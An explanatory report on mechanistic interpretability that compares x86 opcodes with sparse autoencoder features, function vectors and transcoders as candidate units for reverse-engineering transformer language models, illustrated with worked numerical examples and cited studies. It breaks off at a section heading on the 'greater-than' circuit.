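# Represented quantities or operations as the basic unit for reverse-engineering neural networks

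## What an opcode does and what would count as one in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by studying the numbers inside it. Researchers often compare this to reverse-engineering software, which means working out how a program works from its compiled file alone. A software analyst usually begins with a disassembler, which turns the file's bytes into a list of named operations such as "add" or "jump". One of the most common interpretability tools with a similar purpose, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal state into a few active "features". A feature typically stands for something the network represents, e.g. that a text is in French. Such a feature is a quantity, whereas "add" is an operation. Whether this difference matters, and whether some other unit would work better, depends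 on how the name of an operation helps a person read a program.

### Decoding one instruction

x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make, carry out the two bytes 01 D8 (in base 16) as "add eax, ebx". EAX and EBX are registers, small storage slots inside the processor that hold 32 bits each. The first byte, 01, is the opcode, the part of the instruction that determines which operation the processor performs. This opcode adds a register to another register or to a memory location. The second byte specifies the operands, the values to be added. D8 is 11 011 000 in binary. According to Intel's *32-Bit Addressing Forms with the ModR/M Byte*, 11 means that the destination is a register rather than a memory location, 011 selects EBX as the source, and 000 selects EAX as the destination. If EAX holds 5 and EBX holds 7, EAX holds 12 afterwards.

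If the second byte is C8 (11 001 000), the processor adds ECX to EAX instead, which changes an operand but not the operation. If the first byte is 03 and the second is still D8, the processor adds EAX to EBX, because 03 encodes addition with the source and destination swapped.

All of this is known before anyone looks at a program. Intel publishes the full instruction set in Volume 2 of its developer's manual, which defines ADD in one line as setting the destination to the destination plus the source. These meanings also last longer than the programs that use them. *ADD*, the entry for this instruction in the manual for the much older 80386 processor, gives the same bytes for adding a constant that are used today. So an analyst who opens an unfamiliar program already knows what its instructions do, but not the purpose of the number in EAX, which might be a bank balance or a count of unread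 messages.

### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and they differ between inputs. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers fixed by training that determine how the network turns earlier activations into later ones.

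The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream after *n* layers is the starting vector for the token plus everything the layers have contributed, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can draw on. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into proportions, and the head adds up "value" vectors in those proportions. For two positions with scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12, so the first position's value vector gets most of the weight.

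The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. It computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual stream, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants that training also fixes, and σ is a nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one hidden unit of this layer, i.e. one row of W₁, the nonlinearity, and the matching column of W₂. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a "gated" variant of the layer, but the simple form is enough for an example.

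Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, currently (3, 1), and the constants are zero. One neuron has input weights (1, −2) and output weights (0, 5). It computes 1×3 − 2×1 = 1, ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the neuron adds (0, 5) to the stream. A second neuron has input weights (−1, 1). It computes −3 + 1 = −2, ReLU turns this into zero, and the neuron adds nothing. The stream is now (3, 6). One of the two neurons was active on this input, so the layer's L0, the number of units active at once, is 1. A lower L0 means a sparser description, with fewer units to examine for each input.

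Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means removing or shrinking it and watching the output. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat ablation as one case of a general procedure. The researcher runs the network normally and records some measure of its output, then runs it again on the same input with one component forced to a different value. The difference between the two measurements is the component's effect. The forced value is often zero, but it can also be the component's average over many inputs or its value on another input. In the example, setting the first neuron to zero leaves the second number of the stream at 1 instead of 6, so the neuron's effect on that number is 5.

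A network can apparently store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Chris Olah's 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a toy network that fits five features into two dimensions when each feature occurs rarely enough. If the five directions are evenly spaced, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, and a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. However, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, because their directions all partly align with its axis. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can also respond to several features when the network has enough dimensions to represent each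 feature separately.

### Olah's table and the case for variables

The comparison with compiled programs is older than the talk. Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) pairs the two sides as follows.

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
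| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The table has no row for instructions or opcodes. The essay's text partly fills this gap by likening parameters to binary instructions, each describing how earlier activations affect later ones. In the 2023 talk, Olah calls the weights "the assembly instructions" outright. The analogy therefore includes operations, but each weight corresponds to a whole instruction, with no separation between the operation and its operands.

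Olah focuses on the last row, arguing that a network has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand its behaviour case by case. The same is true of ordinary software, but programmers can understand it because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all its inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but understanding a parameter requires knowing what the activations it connects represent. Those activations form vectors with very many dimensions, which are also too large to understand all at once. Programmers handle a large memory by dividing it into variables and understanding them one at a time. Olah concludes that interpretability has to divide activations into independently understandable pieces, and that finding them is arguably "the central task".

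In the talk's example from an image classifier, the weights between two neurons are a small grid of numbers that means little by itself. The grid makes sense once the researcher knows that the earlier neuron detects a dog's head facing right and the later one detects a dog's head together with a neck. The earlier neuron excites the later one when the head is on the side of the neck where it should be.

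The essay makes one exception, for transformers that have attention but no MLP layers. These are simple enough that researchers can describe all their operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, much as one can describe some functions by their arguments and return value alone. The essay also considers the rival view that modularity is the key to understanding a network. Olah replies that a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory did not divide into coherent variables would be far worse.

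This is a good argument that interpretability needs variables, but a weaker one that variables come first, because understanding either variables or operations requires understanding the other. Olah observes that a statement like y = x + 5 is meaningless unless one knows what x and y are, but adds that their meaning ultimately comes from how operations elsewhere in the program use them. An analyst concludes that a memory location is a loop counter because the program adds one to it on each pass and compares it with a limit, which the analyst could notice only by recognising "add" and "compare". In ordinary reverse engineering, this circularity is harmless because the processor's manual defines the operations, so it is reasonable to treat variables as the remaining problem.

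### The instruction set that is already known

A network's lowest-level operations are also known. *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy* presents a small GPT-style model that Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote without any machine-learning library. He builds the whole model from addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms, exponentials and ReLU; softmax is a combination of exponentials, addition and division. The same script trains and runs the model. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) puts it at 200 lines and quotes its opening note, "This file is the complete algorithm."

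In one sense, then, the disassembly of a transformer is finished, but it explains very little. A compiled program contains many different instructions, and their sequence is much of what distinguishes a spreadsheet from a game. A standard transformer runs the same sequence of multiplications, additions and nonlinearities whatever it has learned. Replacing all the weights of a translation model with those of a model of the same shape trained on chess games would not change the list of operations. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, which at this level are more like constants than opcodes, similar to the 5 encoded in the instruction "add eax, 5".

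The dispute is therefore about a higher-level unit, which researchers have to recover from the trained network because no manual lists it. Mueller and colleagues complain that studies often leave their basic causal units undefined. They compare candidates partly by whether a unit is part of the network itself, as a neuron is, or comes from a separate model trained on top of it. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), even the word "feature" can refer to a neuron, a direction in activation space or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour), and this ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) takes the milder view that neurons, features and circuits are compatible descriptions of the same computation at different scales.

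*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an analysis will fail if it rests on a wrong assumption about a network's basic "representational and processing units". Units of representation and units of processing are different things, but definitions of a feature tend to shift between the two. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Barez and colleagues call the feature the fundamental unit of a network's representations, and define it as a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to some concept and has a causal bearing on it. Olah's essay favours a similar definition, in which features are the independent units into which a representation divides. In the talk eight months later, Olah suspects that a feature is something like "a fundamental unit of the neural network's computation", but admits to having no proper definition. The units of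 representation and computation might turn out to be the same, but experiments would have to show that.

### Five tests for a learned opcode

The field has no agreed standard for when a learned unit counts as an operation. The five conditions below, called the opcode tests in this report, are based on what x86 opcodes do. Real opcodes meet some of them only loosely, so it would be unfair to apply them more strictly to a network's units.

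1. The unit names an operation and not a value. "Add" qualifies and "12" does not. In a network, "this text is French" is a value, while "make the verb agree with its subject" would be an operation. The line is not perfectly clean in x86, which has an increment instruction with the number one built into it.

2. The unit applies to varying operands. Opcode 01 can add any general register to any other. A learned unit that always turns one particular direction into one other particular direction is more like an instruction with its operands welded in. A few real opcodes are partly like this, e.g. 04, which adds a constant to the lowest byte of EAX and to nothing else.

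3. The unit has the same effect wherever it occurs. An addition on the first page of a listing is the same operation as one on the last, and a learned unit should not do one thing in legal prose and another in Python code. Context does matter to x86 at the level of bytes. In 64-bit mode 48 01 D8 is a single instruction that adds two 64-bit registers, but in 32-bit mode the 48 is an instruction of its own, which subtracts one from EAX. A disassembler that starts one byte late in 01 D8 takes D8 for the beginning of a floating-point instruction. Once the mode and the starting point are settled, though, the surrounding program no longer affects the meaning.

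4. The unit belongs to a limited vocabulary that different programs share. Every x86 program draws on the instructions in Intel's Volume 2. The vocabulary does grow, and Intel has a separate document for instructions planned for future processors. It also stops at the edge of the processor family, since the ARM chips in most phones have a different one. For networks, a modest version of the test asks whether the same units recur throughout one model, and a demanding version whether they recur in models that developers trained separately. There is some reason to hope for the second. Barez and colleagues find support for the idea that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, though less for the idea that their internal representations match.

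5. The decoded units together run and reproduce the program. An assembler can turn a complete and correct disassembly back into a working file. In practice disassemblers make mistakes, e.g. by treating stored data as code, but an attempt to run the result will often expose the error. The counterpart for a network is to put the learned units in place of the original layers and compare the outputs, preferably on inputs that played no part in finding the units.

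Multiplication, addition, ReLU and softmax easily pass all five tests, so passing is not enough to make a unit useful. The tests are for units that researchers recover from a trained network, and a person must also learn something from such a unit that the literal arithmetic does not show. A unit that fails can still be useful. For example, a feature that reliably marks French text may help someone monitor a model even if it does not qualify as an operation.

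The weight from the dog-head detector to the head-and-neck detector passes some of the tests and fails others. Once both ends are labelled, it describes an operation, roughly "if there is a head here, add this much to the evidence for a head with a neck". But it has one fixed source and one fixed destination, and no other weight in the network has to do anything similar. A network described this way has as many instructions as weights, hundreds of billions in the largest models Olah's essay considered, and each occurs once. Some researchers therefore look for larger pieces of the weights that work together as one mechanism, while others keep the features and look for operations that map one feature to another.

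## Sparse autoencoders: features as represented quantities

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides activations into something like the variables that Olah argues are needed. It is a small, separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model under study, without changing that model's weights. Each hidden unit of the SAE is a feature, with one direction for reading the activation and another for reconstructing it.

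### The objective and a worked example

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the encoder and decoder as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

where x is an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one position after one layer. The encoder turns x into z, a list of feature strengths, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets most of them to zero. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Because of superposition, SAEs usually have far more features than the activation has dimensions. One set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has about 65,000 features for activations of 2,304 numbers.

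The classic training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, which pushes training towards descriptions with few active features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each direction usually has a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

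Suppose the activation is (2, 3, 4) and an SAE has learned the four features below. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the same directions for the encoder and decoder and sets the constants to zero.

| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Legal text | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| Recipe | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Question | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | −2 | 0 |

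The figure for legal text, for example, is 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5. The decoder computes 2×(1, 0, 0) + 5×(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4), so two features rebuild the activation exactly and L0 is 2. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1×7 = 0.70. Strengths of 1.95 and 4.95 would give a slightly lower loss of 0.005 + 0.69 = 0.695, where 0.005 is the error and 0.69 is the penalty. The L1 penalty therefore makes an SAE underestimate feature strengths. Newer "TopK" SAEs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths and dropping the penalty.

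The result, "French text 2, legal text 5", resembles the list of variables and current values that a debugger prints when a program stops at a breakpoint. The names are added later, usually by a person or another language model that looks at the texts on which each feature is most active. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes (simple detectors of one property each) that have no labels yet. The list doesn't show what the network does next. The loss contains only x and x̂, so two networks that were identical up to this layer and completely different after it would yield the same SAE.

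### Why the operations do not follow from the features

A researcher could train one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, then try to read from the weights how each earlier feature affects each later one. This would work if the layer had no nonlinearity. Multiplying an earlier feature's direction by the layer's weights, and then by the direction a later feature reads, would give a single number for the effect that held on every input.

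With a nonlinearity it does not. A feature's direction usually overlaps with the input weights of many neurons, and each neuron adds up contributions from all the active features before applying its nonlinearity. So whether a neuron passes on one feature's contribution depends on the other active features. For example, two features, A and B, might have strengths a and b and feed into two ReLU neurons. The first neuron receives a − b and the second receives a + b − 4. A later feature, C, receives the first neuron's output minus the second's.

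| b | C's input when a = 2 | C's input when a = 0 | Effect of A on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −2 |

A has the same strength in every row, but it excites C in the first row and inhibits C in the others. One can list every case for two neurons, but this is impractical for the thousands in a language model's MLP layer.

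Researchers can still measure the effect on particular inputs, and they build circuits this way. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes earlier work that arranged SAE features into "sparse feature circuits", subnetworks that have a causal effect on a behaviour. These findings hold for the inputs tested, but on a new input different neurons may be on, and the same two features may interact differently.

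Attention is somewhat easier to read from the weights. Liu and Deng multiplied feature directions by the query and key weights of the next layer's heads to get an approximate attention score for any pair of features. They used the scores to pick features that should strongly direct a head's attention, then removed them while the model ran. On the query side, removing these features changed attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did, depending on the layer and model. On the key side, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37. The weights evidently reveal part of what attention does with a feature, but the final proportions also depend on what is at every other position, because of the softmax.

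In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much a feature's effect depends on context in practice. They removed one feature at a time after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded the change in the logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the residual stream, scaled by the feature's strength. If later layers treated that direction consistently, the changes in the logits would also point in the same direction across contexts.

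Features involved in recalling which country a city is in almost never had one consistent direction of effect. Among those with enough data, 5 of 7,715 did in a ReLU SAE, and 14 of 1,167 did in a TopK SAE. Effects that stayed within a few directions were more common, at 14% of features in the ReLU SAE and 36% in the TopK SAE. Most of the remaining features fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues tested for. The experiment covers one layer of a small model and measures effects at the end of the network, after many layers may have altered them. Effects on the next layer may be more consistent.

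### Features of the activations or features of the network

All of this assumes that the SAE has at least found the right variables. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it may not have. The post claims that a method which looks at one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find "features of the activations", patterns that summarise the activations well but can differ from the features the network uses in its computations. It gives four examples.

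In the first, a network takes two inputs, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve in the training data. The network treats them as independent and never uses this relationship, but a dictionary trained on the activations would still describe the curve.

In the second example, the activations lie on a curve that later layers treat as 100 separate features, with finer divisions where precision matters. An SAE with 500 features would cut the same curve into 500 pieces. Most of these pieces would not match the 100 features, and the activations alone do not show where precision matters.

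In the third, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE will learn four combined features, such as "red square", because only one is active at a time, whereas separate colour and shape features would need two active. Apollo Research concedes in the comments that this does not always happen. For instance, if three colours and three shapes were present in every combination, nine combined features would be active but only six separate ones, so the SAE would learn the separate ones. The network might be using either scheme in both cases, so sparsity does not reliably show which one it uses.

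The last example is the most relevant to operations. An MLP layer with ten ReLU neurons computes an approximation of x². Its outputs form a ten-dimensional vector, but the next layer uses only one direction in it, the weighted sum that approximates x². The other nine directions are by-products of the calculation method. Training an SAE on the ten outputs cannot reveal which direction the next layer uses. In a more realistic version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, each using ten neurons, so the used and unused directions all overlap. Many of the resulting SAE features might look roughly interpretable, because they would cluster around real tasks, yet interact with the next layer in ways that make little sense.

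One good objection from readers of the post was that a researcher can intervene on a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. This test would rule out the curve in the first example, because removing the curve would not have the expected effect. The test is less effective against a direction that is merely close to the right one, because that direction would largely pass too.

Another reader argued that "red square" and "red circle" are still concepts a person can understand, and that adding up their effects recovers the effect of "red". Apollo Research replied that the same defence would justify studying raw neurons, which contain all of the information with no reconstruction error, and that the entire task is to work out which combinations the network uses. The reader answered that knowing which human concepts are present is valuable in itself, even if they are grouped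 wrongly. That seems right for monitoring a model, but this knowledge is less helpful for finding operations, because a network's single rule about red things would show up as two rules that look unrelated, one for squares and one for circles.

A third objection was that weights alone cannot settle whether a system is safe. A network that separates A from B may be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and finding that out requires data. This is a reason to study activations at some point, but not a reason to study them one layer at a time. The post conceded that its own case was "not a knockdown argument". As remedies, it proposed adding information from other layers, from gradients (how later results respond to small changes) or from the weights.

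Later evidence gives the worry some support. Hoang and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs frozen at random starting values did about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behaviour and supporting simple classifiers. If so, good scores on those tasks cannot show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

### Current uses and limits

Researchers still use SAEs widely, often for purposes that don't require understanding the network's operations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses them to filter training data, retrieve documents and remove knowledge from a model. Another common use is steering, which changes what a model writes by holding a feature at a chosen strength.

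The evidence on steering is mixed. According to Hoang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that simpler methods often beat SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributed much of SAEs' poor performance to the choice of features, and *Steering LLMs?* reports that SAEs can outperform the simple methods. Even with better selection, SAEs are limited because the features they learn depend on the dictionary's size and the random seed. One paper cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

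### Features that promote an output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes features by what activates them and by how they affect the output. A feature whose label fits its inputs perfectly can still be nearly useless for steering towards that label. Steering worked much better with features whose direction favours certain output tokens and which make those tokens more likely when the model generates text.

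Liu and Deng looked for such features without running the model, by multiplying each feature's direction by the unembedding, the final matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. One feature in Gemma-2-9B most raises the logits of "freezer", "ice" and "coldest", and another those of "your" in several languages. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models they studied had a coherent set of top tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. These shares depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds, so the trend across layers is more informative. Removing a feature with a coherent set changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar size without one.

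A feature described as "promote the word 'your'" is closer to an operation than one described as "this text is French", but it has no operands to vary. A programmer can choose the constant that opcode 04 adds, whereas this feature always promotes the same few tokens.

Hoang and colleagues found features that are better candidates for operations. They gave Gemma-2-2B tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying whatever followed an earlier run of random words, or giving the label that the prompt had assigned to a pair of words. They selected the features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, regardless of the particular words. Only nine features in a TopK SAE qualified for the labelling task. Removing them cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6%. Of all the features selected for copying or labelling,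 40% were selected for both.

These features affected the logits even less consistently than the city features did. Of the 239 features selected across three kinds of SAE and four tasks, three pushed the logits in a single direction. This inconsistency is a drawback for steering a model, but an operation with varying operands should behave this way. Copying "apple" and copying "car" raise the logits of different tokens, just as adding EBX to EAX gives different results when the registers hold different values. However, the experiment does not distinguish such an operation from a feature meaning "an answer belongs here", which would also be active on nearly every example and whose removal could also ruin accuracy.

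### Function vectors

Work that did not use SAEs provides stronger evidence that activations can specify an operation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a model will usually continue with "dirty", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites.

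To find where the model represents the task, they first ran the model on many such prompts and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated any task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, they kept the ten with the largest effect across tasks. The antonym function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. The same heads give different vectors for other tasks, such as translation and naming capital cities.

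Adding a vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model made it perform the task without examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the larger Llama 2 (70B). These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the rate of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. The English–French vector changed the continuation of 'The word "daily" means' from "every day" to "tous les jours".

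Two results suggest that these vectors do more than favour a set of likely answers. Adding them in late layers had much less effect, as one would expect if the layers in between must process them to produce the answer. When Todd and colleagues replaced the vectors with others built to favour the same top 100 output tokens, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Some vectors could also be combined by addition and subtraction. Subtracting "copy the first item of a list" from "give the capital of the first item", and adding "copy the last item", produced a vector for the capital of the last item. This vector gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% when GPT-J worked from ten examples. A vector built the same way for translating the last item into French was right only 6% of the time.

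Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, repeated the exercise on 12 tasks and six newer models with a simpler method, subtracting the average activations without examples from the average activations with them. Vectors for the past tense were 82% to 98% accurate. Vectors also transferred to new wordings of a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy barely fell for antonyms and fell by about ten percentage points for the past tense. Even vectors that worked more than 90% of the time favoured almost no correct answers when converted directly into tokens, and Nadaf concludes that they encode "computational instructions". The vectors mostly worked on tasks the model could already do to some extent without help, so they seem to draw on existing skills.

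Other follow-ups make the vectors look less like general-purpose instructions. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the language and type of question as well as the wording. They found that vectors for the same relation taken from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. They also added three antonym vectors to a prompt about the word "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, the one from French prompts made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly made an opening bracket more likely. A different set of heads represented the relation similarly across formats, but vectors from these heads usually steered the model less strongly.

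Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that in the two cases they tested, a function vector did not recreate the state that a model reaches by itself. The vectors were 77 times as large as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and at natural size they did almost nothing. Transplanting the activation from a correct prompt at that layer did not help either. These results may overstate the problem for the original experiments, because Shih and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 15 and 10, while the formula in Todd and colleagues' paper has no multiplier. But they do show that a vector can trigger a task without being the signal the network normally uses for it.

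*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors could not induce tasks in Gemma 3 models. When *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) fed similar task vectors to an SAE, more than ten features activated on average, most of them irrelevant. A clean-up procedure removed 50% to 80% of the active features without weakening the vectors' effect, and revealed "task-execution features", including one for antonyms. This suggests that the SAE's dictionary already contained some operation-like features.

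### Instructions are also data

Being only a pattern of activations does not rule out a function vector being an operation. Nearly all modern computers are stored-program machines, which keep instructions in the same memory as other data. An x86 program that reads the bytes 01 D8 as a 16-bit integer gets the number 55,297, and it can copy them or send them over the internet like any other number. They make the processor add EBX to EAX only when it reaches them as its next instruction.

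A function vector can still count as an opcode if weights elsewhere carry out the operation, because the byte 01 also contains no adder and only selects circuitry already in the processor. A function vector apparently selects something already in the later layers, and it applies to whatever word the prompt supplies, so it does quite well on the first two opcode tests. The results of Opiełka and colleagues are evidence against it on the third test, which requires the same effect everywhere.

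A larger difference is that identifying a function vector explains less than identifying an opcode. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references, values that a program stores so that it can run a particular function later. In x86, the address in a "call" instruction would be a closer match than an opcode. An analyst can use the address to find which function runs, but then has to disassemble that function to learn what it does. An "add" instruction needs no disassembly of this kind because Intel's manual defines it completely. The steps GPT-J takes to find an antonym are still unknown, so the vector identifies the procedure without explaining it. It is also unclear how much of a network's work starts this way. Todd and colleagues chose their tasks by hand, and they do not regard function vectors as a full account even of in-context learning.

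Shih and colleagues' other experiment separates the instruction, the operand and the machinery more cleanly. They fine-tuned language models to follow a series of moves in a small puzzle and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the current state's token to encode the opposite bit, without changing the visible text. The model's next state then followed from the edited bit on 80% of test items in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for comparable edits in random directions. When they kept the edit and swapped the next move, the result changed to match the new move.

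The hidden bit therefore works as an operand, and the move, which is only a token in the prompt, selects the operation applied to it. In both versions, one or two directions were enough to store the bit, but the versions differed in how they updated it. In the first, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect, while in the second no single component accounted for more than 24%.

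## Transcoders: features that also compute

An SAE receives an activation vector and has to rebuild the same vector. A transcoder receives the vector that enters an MLP layer and has to predict what the layer will add to the residual stream. Other researchers had already proposed the idea, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore it in detail. In the same notation as the SAE, a transcoder computes

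z = ReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

ŷ = zW_dec + b_dec

and its training loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its training target, which is MLP(x) instead of x, so it has to learn what the layer does with its input.

A transcoder is itself an MLP layer, but it has many more hidden units than the original and only a few are active at once. A researcher can therefore replace the original layer with the transcoder and run the model. The two layers sometimes resemble each other very closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features nearly coincide with single neurons of the original layer.

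### One feature as a conditional instruction

A transcoder feature consists of a direction it reads, a threshold and a direction it writes. Suppose a feature reads (1, 3, −2), has a threshold of 3 (a constant of −3 in b_enc) and writes (0, 1, 4). If the vector entering the layer is (1, 2, 1), the feature computes 1 + 6 − 2 = 5, which is 2 above the threshold, so it adds 2 × (0, 1, 4) = (0, 2, 8) to the stream. If the vector is (1, 1, 1), the result is 2, which is below the threshold, so the feature adds nothing.

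SAE features also have a read and a write direction, but an SAE has to reconstruct its input, so the two directions tend to be similar. Liu and Deng found them closely aligned in the Gemma 2 SAEs. A transcoder feature can read from one direction and write to a quite different one.

This is much like a conditional instruction, such as "if this quantity exceeds 3, add the excess to that one." It does better than an SAE feature on the first opcode test, which requires an operation rather than a value, but it does badly on the second because its source and destination never change. Every feature in a transcoder also follows the same steps: read, compare with a threshold, and write. Only the constants differ, so a transcoder with a million features is more like a million copies of one instruction than a million opcodes. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes a related point by describing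 the transcoder as a way of splitting weights into pieces, each made of one read vector and one write vector.

### The connection between two features

The advantage of transcoders for studying circuits comes from the residual stream, which is a sum. Take a feature C in a later layer, with read direction r_C. Before applying its threshold, C computes r_C · x, where x is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written. If a transcoder stands in for one of those layers, that layer's part of the sum is each active feature's strength multiplied by its write direction. A feature A with strength z_A and write direction w_A therefore contributes

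z_A × (w_A · r_C)

The strength z_A depends on the input, but the dot product w_A · r_C depends only on the trained weights, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

Suppose C is the feature from the earlier example, which reads (1, 3, −2) with a threshold of 3. If A writes (0, 2, 1), its connection to C is 0 + 6 − 2 = 4. If another feature, B, writes (1, 0, 1), its connection is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. With nothing else in the stream, C behaves as follows.

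| Strength of A | Strength of B | From A | From B | Total | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A contributes 4 per unit of its strength, regardless of B's strength. In the previous section's SAE example, A's effect on C changed from +2 to −2 as B varied, because a layer of ReLU neurons lay between A and C. Here the nonlinearity is inside the features, so one feature affects the next only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

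Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose removing this feature on one text stops a later feature from activating. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active when the later one is not. Testing more texts helps, but can't cover every case. Connection strengths let the researcher list everything that could directly drive the later feature, including features absent from the text at hand. The input-dependent part shows which of these features mattered on a given text.

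The same calculation works for tokens, because each token enters the model as a fixed vector. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the tokens most strongly connected to one first-layer feature included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

The fixed number covers only the direct path between two features at the same token position, and A may also affect C through features in the layers between them. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream by an input-dependent factor before each layer. When information comes from another position, the contribution also depends on the head's attention weight for that position. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, describes the connections as fixed along paths that pass only through MLP layers and specific to each prompt along paths that involve attention.

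### The first experiments and the "greater-than" circuit

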